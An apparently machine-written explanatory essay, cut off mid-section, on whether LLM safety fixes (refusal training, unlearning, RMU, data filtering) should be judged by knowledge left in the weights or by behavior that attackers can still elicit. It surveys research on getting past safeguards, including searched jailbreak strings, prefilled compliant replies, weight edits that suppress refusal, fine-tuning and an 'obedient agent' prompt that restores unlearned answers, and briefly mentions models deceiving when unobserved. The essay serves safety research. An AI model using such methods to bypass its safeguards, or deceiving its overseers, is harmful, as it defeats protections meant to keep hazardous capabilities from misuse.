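# Judging a language-model safety fix by residual knowledge or by residual behavior

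## What a safety fix changes in a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting how a text will continue, one short piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, that includes material on pathogens, poisons and computer intrusion. A safety fix is any change to the model, its training or the system around it that is meant to stop a specified harmful output or conduct. There are two competing standards for judging such fixes. The first, residual behavior, is how much of the harmful output someone with a stated degree of access and resources can still get from the fixed model. The second is residual knowledge, the amount of hazardous information that remains in the model's weights (the stored numbers that determine what it does), even if that information never appears in the output.

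The standards can give different verdicts on models that respond identically. Suppose three models are asked the same dangerous question, such as how to make a strain of influenza more infectious, and all reply, "I can't help with that." The refusal-trained model has the answer, but its developer trained it to decline. The unlearned model used to have the answer, but its developer then ran a procedure meant to make it behave as if it had never been trained on the relevant papers. The untaught model was never trained on those papers, because its developer removed them from the training text beforehand. It declines because it learned a polite reply for questions of this sort.

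An ordinary safety test scores only a model's replies to questions, so it gives all three the same mark. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They started from Zephyr-7B, a small chat model that correctly answered 64.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gets 25%. A refusal-trained version scored 27.9%, and two versions treated with different unlearning methods scored 29.5% and 29.9%. Those three scores are too close to show which model had which treatment.

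In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small network on English and Korean text and another on English alone to serve as the untaught model, which they call the oracle. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two agreed almost perfectly. When both networks were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one relearned the language quickly and the oracle did not. A network that started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle was about as slow as the oracle itself, so the bilingual network's speed must have come from what its weights held before the copying began. The result was the same with multiplication and division in place of Korean. The experiment shows that networks with very different weights can behave almost identically, though these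 are toy models of around 100 million parameters, and results for Korean may not carry over to hazardous subjects such as virology.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers and screens every request may not care much which of the three it has, but one that plans to publish the weights, fears their theft, or lets customers train the model further should care a great deal. The difference also matters to regulators. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, note that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression of the output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

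### Weights, training and access

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. They stay fixed between conversations once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the model computes afresh, layer by layer, for each input. A thief who copies a model copies its weights, and can then produce activations by running the model on any text he chooses.

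Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained the models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is modest by commercial standards. Post-training, the shorter stage that follows, turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Most safety training happens in this stage.

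Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own documents, but it can also undo a safety fix, sometimes unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undid earlier attempts at durable fixes.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are clever wordings, and others are near-gibberish strings that a search algorithm finds by trial and error. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, needed fewer than 50 steps of such a search to make a 34-billion-parameter model answer two questions it had refused, one on biology and one on hacking. The search didn't change the model's weights, so the model must already have been capable of producing some answer to both questions.

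With closed weights, the developer keeps the model on its own machines, gives users access through a website or programming interface, and can monitor and filter the traffic. When the weights are open, anyone can download the parameters, run them privately and change them, and the developer cannot recall the copies if a problem turns up later.

### Four kinds of fix

Refusal training teaches the model during post-training to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, but its target is the text of the reply. Łucki and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains the model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. For each hazardous question, the preferred reply was one of 80 stock refusals and the other was the correct answer.

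Unlearning also changes a trained model's weights, but its aim is more ambitious: the model should behave as if it had never trained on the chosen material. It needs a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set so that the model becomes worse at predicting it, while normal training on the retain set limits the damage elsewhere. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Ren and colleagues express this ideal as the smallest possible distance between the two models' outputs. But a model can come very close to matching those outputs and still keep the knowledge, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual network did with its Korean. *Distinguishable Deletion*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning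 conference ICML, argues that existing methods steer a model away from a few particular answers, while related knowledge spread through its internal representations may survive.

Choosing the forget and retain sets is difficult. For biology, Li and colleagues put the papers behind their hazardous test questions into the forget set and general biology papers into the retain set, then found that their method worked better with Wikipedia articles as the retain set. On a general exam, their unlearned Zephyr-7B's college biology score fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is worse than guessing and would make it a poor tutor for a student of infectious disease.

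Representation-level interventions target the activations. The best-known one is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, and it adjusts the weights so as to make this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

$h(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the model processes the text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations for texts $x_f$ from the forget set toward a random direction $u$, with strength $c$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for texts $x_r$ from the retain set close to their original values. In effect, the model's processing of hazardous subjects becomes noise, while its processing of other subjects stays the same. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activations for harmful text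 to be at right angles to the original ones.

RMU is intended for unlearning and works by changing a model's internal representations, but researchers disagree about what it achieves. Li and colleagues, who introduced an earlier form of the method, presented it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, while Ren and colleagues classify it as suppression.

Data filtering removes hazardous documents before a model is trained. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract keywords from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, then searched every training document for them. One version of the filter removed every document with at least two matches, while another passed those documents to a second model that judged their content. The stricter version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. Filtering can't fix a model that has already been trained on the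 material, and Li and colleagues note that a user can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

Input and output classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous questions before they reach the model or dangerous replies before they reach the user. They are safety fixes too, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues count some input filters as a form of unlearning, but Łucki and colleagues do not, because a filter leaves any hazardous knowledge in place. The stricter usage seems better, because someone who copies the weights does not have to copy the filter.

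### WMDP, and what a score on it means

Much of the evidence on these fixes comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. The sets used later are somewhat smaller. Łucki and colleagues count 1,273 questions in biology and 1,987 in cybersecurity, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 408 in chemistry.

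The questions are milder than the name suggests. One asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist needs to know. Li and colleagues deliberately left out sensitive material and asked about its precursors, neighbors and components. To check that scores on these questions reflect knowledge of the sensitive material, they also tested two models on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on the unpublished questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

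Testers usually score WMDP by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, this means that even a model that was about to refuse gets a score. Refusals are also rare. Of the four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, only one refused any questions, and it refused less than 2% of them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) relies on this when it treats chemistry scores as a lower bound on what a released model could do without its safeguards. An assistant with ordinary refusal training should therefore keep most of its WMDP score. Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model dropped to 27.9%, presumably because its training had made correct answers less likely on the subjects WMDP tests.

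Recent models score well. The four in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* score between 78% and 86% in biology, and those in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score between 58.6% and 78.2% in chemistry. The Beam report adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability, and there are several reasons to take that caution seriously. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% in biology, so they also tested on 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the options alone. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model can answer correctly from memory without understanding the material. A broad question set can also raise a model's score. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities with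 its own bank of 3,773 questions, accuracy fell by up to 16.8 points from the full bank to a narrower hazard-related subset.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The claim about low scores is reasonable for a model nobody has tampered with. But after a safety fix, it assumes that the knowledge is gone, when the model may still have it and just not show it in its answers.

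### Facts, skills and dispositions

Even a valid high score does not show that a model can help someone do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The language-model group got further through the intermediate steps, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a larger difference on computer-based tasks, reporting that novices with language models were about four times as accurate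 as novices with the internet alone. Both studies tested the models of their time, so neither settles how much current models help.

The gap between the two studies comes partly from the difference between facts and skills. A fact is information a model can state, such as which mutation researchers observed in which virus. A skill is the ability to carry out a task, such as finding the flaw in a program or working out why a cell culture keeps dying. WMDP mostly tests facts, though hundreds of its cybersecurity questions require a model to read code.

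A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as deceiving when nobody is watching. A fix can aim at any of the three, and there is some reason to expect different results. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out biological knowledge gave durable protection, but other teams that filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues guess that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, there may be no set of documents that a developer could remove to leave a model unable to deceive.

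## Residual behavior and the standard set by refusal training

Whether a fixed model is still dangerous depends on who is trying to misuse it and what they have to work with. Call the set of attacks open to that person $A$, and the budget of money, time and skill $B$. The residual behavior of a model $M$ is the worst result that any affordable attack can get:

$$R(M; A, B) = \max_{a \in A,\ \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B} H(M, a)$$

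$H(M,a)$ measures how harmful the model's output is under attack $a$. It can be a severity grade for a single reply or the share of a list of harmful requests that the model answers. The definition takes a maximum because an attacker needs only one method that works.

A developer who says that a fix works tells us very little without also giving $A$ and $B$. Adding attacks to $A$ or money to $B$ can raise the maximum but never lower it, because the attacker can still do everything he could before.

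### How access changes the result

In ordinary use, someone types a harmful request and reads the reply. A determined user with the same access can try thousands of wordings, use published jailbreaks or spread a request over several conversations. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload training examples, although the developer keeps the weights and can screen the uploads. Someone who has the weights can do all of this in private, without filters, and can also edit the weights directly.

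Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a refusal-trained model from 2024. The model gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests they took from a public collection. The share rose to 20% when they also wrote the opening words of a compliant reply for the model to continue, and to 85% when they edited the weights to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. In a separate set of runs, the share was 76.6% after fine-tuning and 99% after the weight edit.

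Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the weight edit produced a harmful reply. This is a reasonable way to estimate a maximum, but the extra tries probably explain part of the gap between 13% for plain asking and 85% for the edit. Still, the edit involved no training, so the model must already have had the means to answer, as with a jailbreak.

### How refusal training works

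Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a good example because its objective fits on one line. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to train a model on human preferences. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the original procedure, the model writes both answers and people choose between them, but a developer who wants refusals can specify the pairs.

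Łucki and colleagues trained their refusal model on pairs of responses to questions that GPT-4 wrote from hazardous papers, marking the refusal as preferred and the correct answer as rejected. They reversed the labels for harmless questions, since a model trained only on hazardous pairs might learn to refuse everything. Hazardous pairs made up half of the training mix, harmless pairs a quarter and general conversation a quarter.

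The developer then makes a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and trains the other copy to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\bigr)\bigr], \qquad g(y) = \log q(y \mid x) - \log q_0(y \mid x)$$

$q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$ in response to $x$, and $q_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen copy, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer $y$ has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The two copies are identical at the start, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the refusal's probability rises relative to the hazardous answer's. Each training step pushes the refusal's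 probability up and the hazardous answer's down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the probability of the refusal relative to that of the hazardous answer. Suppose training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the hazardous answer, which raises the ratio between them fourfold. Training would achieve the same loss by halving the probability of the refusal and cutting that of the hazardous answer to an eighth. The probability that both answers lose in the second case goes to other replies, which the loss does not measure.

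Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that this happens and can backfire. When they used this kind of training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem was worst for pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs from the data reduced it. A stock refusal has little in common with a correct answer about virology, so the risk was probably lower with Łucki and colleagues' data.

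The loss has no term for what the model knows. Rafailov and colleagues wanted the knowledge to stay. They describe the task as selecting desired behavior from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. Their example is a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also favors small changes over thorough removal of knowledge.

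Studies of models before and after DPO found only small internal changes. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. The average toxicity of its output fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet every parameter vector stayed almost parallel to its original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and the components that promoted insults were still in place. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to bypass those components, and they restored the toxic output by reactivating the components.

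Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and again found that the weights had hardly changed, but they corrected the earlier explanation. Reduced activation of "toxic neurons" accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, and slight shifts across a very large number of other neurons accounted for most of the rest. Both studies concern toxicity, which is closer to a disposition than to a set of facts, so they don't show that DPO leaves knowledge of pathogens intact. A small change in the weights also doesn't prove that little was lost, since in these models a small change was enough to change the output greatly.

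### What counts as a pass

A refusal-trained model passes if it gives few harmful answers to the test requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why this can be a weak test when training concentrates on the request. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It refused when the wording sounded malicious, but gave full details when asked for the same information in neutral wording.

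Yuan and colleagues' alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the reply. One grader marks its safety, $s$, and another its helpfulness, $h$, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product $h \cdot s$. A thorough answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, because $s$ is 0. A refusal can still score well if it offers useful alternatives. The researchers compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each prompt. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also focuses on outputs.

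The new method applies the residual-behavior standard more directly than refusal training does, because it grades the harm in the reply itself. Like refusal training, it doesn't measure what knowledge remains in the weights. A model that can give a general answer and leave out the dangerous detail may even need to know which detail is dangerous.

### Average and worst case

A low rate of harmful answers is an average, whereas residual behavior is a maximum. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the difference precise. They define the elicitation probability $p(x)$ of a query $x$ as the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. For $n$ queries, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are

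$$\max_{i \le n}\, p(x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The worst-query risk is the success rate of the most successful query in the batch. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the $n$ replies is harmful if the model answers each query once.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to any query, while another always refuses except for one wording in every 100,000, which works every time. Both have the same average rate of harmful replies. A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 99% chance of finding no failures in either model, and a million random queries would almost certainly draw a harmful reply from both. But the worst-query risk is 0.00001 for the first model and 1 for the second. Once someone posts a wording that works on the second model, everyone who copies it gets the harmful answer on the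 first try.

Jones and colleagues also found that testers can estimate how likely rare failures are before seeing one. The largest elicitation probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so a line fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in a small test could predict the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger batch. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful because a developer may test only thousands of queries before releasing a product that answers billions.

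### Propensity and capability

Refusal training mainly changes what a model tends to do (its propensity) rather than what it can do (its capability). In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model is capable of a task if it would usually succeed if it tried. On their account, a model may know how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

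Researchers have to measure what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. Across the models in *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of unsafe tendencies, general capability and safety correlated at only about 0.10. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways.

Propensities are also fairly easy to change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing a model on a scale from −3 to +3 for a trait such as risk aversion by using written instructions to shift it to different points on the scale and scoring its answers. An attacker can also use written instructions to shift a model's propensities. When nobody is attacking, a model's residual behavior is roughly its propensity to answer harmful requests. As attacks get stronger,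 residual behavior approaches the model's capability, because a successful jailbreak or weight edit removes the model's tendency to refuse but not its ability to answer.

### The argument that only outputs matter

The argument for judging a fix by the model's outputs is that a model harms people only through what it outputs, which developers can observe. On this view, knowledge that nobody can elicit is harmless, so a developer who has shown that nobody can elicit the harmful output does not need to check what knowledge remains in the weights.

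This argument has two practical points in its favor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioral, because researchers don't understand models' internals well enough to certify a model by examining them. Judging a model by its outputs also lets a developer keep knowledge that has good uses, such as the virology a medical student needs.

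*Harm comes through outputs.* This is nearly true by definition, since a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety depends on outcomes, which depend on where an output is used as well as what it contains. A command that deletes files is harmless in a test folder but disastrous on a hospital's server. The harmful output may also come from a copy that someone has fine-tuned or edited, so testing only the released model leaves out part of $A$. With these two qualifications, the premise seems sound for misuse, although a person whose private data is in the weights may object even if the model never repeats it.

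Developers can observe only some of a model's outputs. A company can log every reply from its own servers, but with billions of queries it must leave nearly all the reading to automatic graders. It can't observe what a stolen or downloaded copy produces. Its own tests also may not represent how the model behaves in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that a typical test describes a dilemma in a few sentences and offers a choice of answers, while an AI agent, a model connected to software tools so that it can act, may have to piece together the same dilemma from emails, chat messages and files, and can then do something about it. They call their evidence preliminary, but it is a good reason not to treat safe test answers as an observation of how the agent behaves.

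The premise that knowledge nobody can elicit harms nobody is hard to deny if "can" covers everyone and every method within their means. A refusal-trained model that met this condition would be as safe as one that had never learned the material. But no model meets it absolutely against someone who holds the weights, because with enough data and computing power that person can teach the subject even to a model that never knew it. The premise is therefore about effort, and means that leftover knowledge does no harm if using it is no easier than starting without it.

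The argument is weakest where it moves from "we did not elicit it" to "nobody can". A tester tries only some of the possible attacks, so the worst behavior found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst behavior possible. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that nobody can search every input. Although one success proves that the harmful output is obtainable, a thousand failures might mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the tester lacked the right attack.

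*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model needs training to acquire. A tester whose prompts fail can't tell which of the two is the case. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't solve this problem, because they assume that deployment queries resemble test queries and that attackers don't adapt to what they see. The forecasts can predict how well further variations on a known trick will work, but not how well a trick that nobody has tried will work. Kuo and colleagues found that defenses for open-weight models that held up fairly well against one kind of attack often did badly against another.

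A failed attempt to elicit harmful output is stronger evidence that attackers will fail too if the tester had more access than they will. If the developer's own staff can't get the harmful output even when they can fine-tune the weights, a member of the public who can only type prompts will probably fail too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* offers some support for this, since the success of certain attacks on the weights and activations correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks that the researchers had held back. Other safeguards around a hosted model can add further protection. Once a developer publishes the weights, its testers no longer have more access than the attackers. They have to rely on greater skill, computing power or patience, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful tasks before releasing them.

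## Residual knowledge and the standard set by unlearning

Unlearning is meant to reduce residual knowledge and not just residual behavior, but researchers use the word loosely. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) list a "heuristic" kind of unlearning that aims, like refusal training, to make a model refuse to produce material from the forget set.

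In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called unlearning. Removal aims to eliminate the effect of chosen training data on the model's weights. Output suppression makes unwanted text less likely to appear, but doesn't guarantee that the model could never produce it. They classify most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, and say that these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

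Even among researchers who do mean removal, there are several definitions, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Equivalence to a retrained model

The usual definition, often called the gold standard, compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The comparison therefore has to be between all the models that each procedure might produce, with their probabilities. Exact unlearning requires the probabilities to be identical. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) also uses a standard relaxed version. Write $M_U$ for the unlearned model and $M_R$ for the retrained one. For every set $O$ of possible models,

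$$\Pr[M_U \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_R \in O] + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[M_R \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_U \in O] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0, a check that flags 10% of retrained models can flag at most about 11% of unlearned ones. Someone who inspects the model then learns almost nothing about whether it was ever trained on the forget set.

Ren and colleagues compare only the two models' outputs. This is a much weaker requirement, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual network would nearly meet it.

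Retraining is rarely possible in practice. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers rely on indirect measures. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) found a deeper problem with judging unlearning by a model's weights. Each training step adjusts the weights by the average effect of a small batch of examples, and quite different batches can have almost the same average effect. A dishonest developer could replace every batch in the training record that contains a deleted example with another that gives the same step, then present the unchanged model as one that never saw the example. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to inspect how the developer made the model.

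This is a serious objection for privacy law, under which a person may have a right to keep their data out of training. It matters less for hazardous knowledge. If harmless documents could have produced the same weights, those weights are still as dangerous as before, regardless of their recorded origin.

A retrained model may also remain hazardous. Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can leave particular documents out of the training data, such as a paper on designing novel viruses, but not a general idea, such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule, because a model may piece it together from many sources. The model can infer what is missing if the developer leaves out too little, but leaving out too much also removes a good deal of ordinary chemistry. A user can also supply missing information. In one of their examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records,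 but the model may still reveal that person's state of health when a user types in their demographic details, because it learned from the records of similar people.

### No information about the answer

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of facts rather than documents. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded. The actual year is 1948, but in a hypothetical second world it is 1949, and every document there gives that year. A developer in each world trains a model and then has it unlearn the date. If the unlearning removed the information, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. The two sets of weights may differ because of randomness in training, but not in any way that depends on the year.

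Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after the initial training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The condition is

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta)) = 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. With two equally likely years, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Suppose an expert could study the weights and then name the right year 90% of the time. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would hold about 0.53 bits of information about the date.

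The condition rules out some fixes that would score perfectly on an ordinary test. For example, "unlearning" might train the model to give the wrong year, so that it answers 1949 in the 1948 world and 1948 in the other. The model would get the question wrong every time, but anyone who knew about the trick could work out the right answer from the wrong one, and the weights would still hold the full bit.

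Deeb and Roger apply the condition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. A model can't be expected to lose the general knowledge that rules out some wrong answers, such as that the WHO was founded a million years ago.

A model can meet the retraining definition without meeting the mutual-information one, and vice versa. Suppose a developer retrains without any document that states the WHO's founding year, but keeps a 1998 news story about its fiftieth anniversary. The retrained model is by definition free of the deleted documents, but the date is probably still in its weights. Replacing a model's weights with random numbers removes all information about the date, but also makes the model useless for everything else. A developer who adopts the mutual-information definition therefore needs a separate test of whether the model has kept what it should.

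### Failure of every extraction attempt

A more practical definition treats knowledge as gone when nobody can extract it. *REBEL* (2026), which uses an evolutionary method to search for revealing prompts, applies this to prompting, on the view that an attacker limited to prompts should not be able to reliably recover anything a model has truly forgotten. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) allows the attacker a list of $B$ candidate answers and counts the attack as successful if the right one is on it. A person whose real work address appears on a short list would hardly consider it deleted. $B$ has to be small compared with the number of plausible answers, though, or an attacker could succeed by guessing.

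If the weights hold no information about an answer, no attack on them can do better than guessing unless the attacker supplies the answer. But failed attacks show that the information is absent only if the attacker has unlimited skill and computing power. An encrypted file contains its text even if nobody without the password will ever read it, and a model could likewise hold knowledge in a form that no practical attack could recover. That model would meet a standard based on residual behavior but not one based on residual knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the knowledge, but they still prefer removal as a target because developers tend to overestimate how well their models resist jailbreaks.

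### Recovered or newly taught

All of these definitions are hard to apply for the same reason. A successful attack shows that the attacked model can produce the information, but the attack itself may have supplied that information.

Some attacks are too simple to supply the answers themselves. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to reply "I don't know" or similar to questions about 30 public figures. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an instruction to play an "absolutely obedient agent" raised the overlap to 0.805, about the same as the 0.794 before unlearning. The instruction contains nothing about these people, so the answers must have come from the weights. But in a version treated with gradient ascent, the same instruction lowered the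 overlap from 0.274 to 0.157. This failure to recover the answers could mean that the knowledge was gone, that it was harder to reach or that the model was too damaged to answer.

Testers look for residual knowledge with stronger attacks, which usually involve training. If a tester trains the model on the hazardous papers and it then answers questions about them, the answers may come from the old weights or from the papers. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, still tests that method by fine-tuning the model on the forget set itself. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does the same but also tests a model retrained without that set. Its new method resisted relearning better than older methods but less well than retraining. The comparison makes the result much easier to interpret, because the retrained model's progress shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning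 is ordinary learning.

Without such a comparison, the speed of relearning is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger note that if a model regains its knowledge after, say, 200 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. A method designed to slow down all fine-tuning would also appear to have removed knowledge.

Testers can instead keep the answers out of the training data. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions. But indirect information can still mislead testers. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from a version of TOFU, a popular collection of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions, supposedly about different people, improved significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed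 and had never been trained on these authors, so the improvement could not have come from recovered knowledge. Presumably the model learned patterns in how the questions and options were worded.

Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues examined an attack in which a computer searches for a 100-token string to put in front of every question. Łucki and colleagues had used it to raise an unlearned model's score on the biology part of WMDP to nearly 55%. Specifying one option out of four takes 2 bits, so listing the answers to 55% of the roughly 1,300 questions would take about $1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430$ bits. A 100-token string drawn from the model's vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain those answers.

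This calculation shows only that the string had room for the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have put the answers to the other 1,290 or so into the string unless it got them from a model. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had practically memorized the test, then searched for a string using that model and seven questions. When they put the string in front of the questions for the original Llama, which hadn't been trained on the test, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. It may be, but the original Llama hadn't unlearned anything, so the string may also have brought out biology it already knew or encouraged a test-taking habit, such as choosing the longest option.

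### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger address this problem by using facts that are unrelated to one another. They split these facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and apply the unlearning method to both. They then train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone infer when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, so training on the first fact shouldn't teach the second. But if unlearning only made the model stop giving the dates, training it to give some of them may bring back the rest.

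They used four sets of questions. "Years" covers when major events of the twentieth century took place. Another set comes from MMLU, a general exam, whose subjects they grouped into ten categories so that the retraining and test questions would come from different fields. They made "WMDP-Deduped" by cutting the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to 785, leaving out questions that test skills and questions that resemble one another. "Random Birthdays" pairs made-up names with random years of birth, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. For each set, they used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing.

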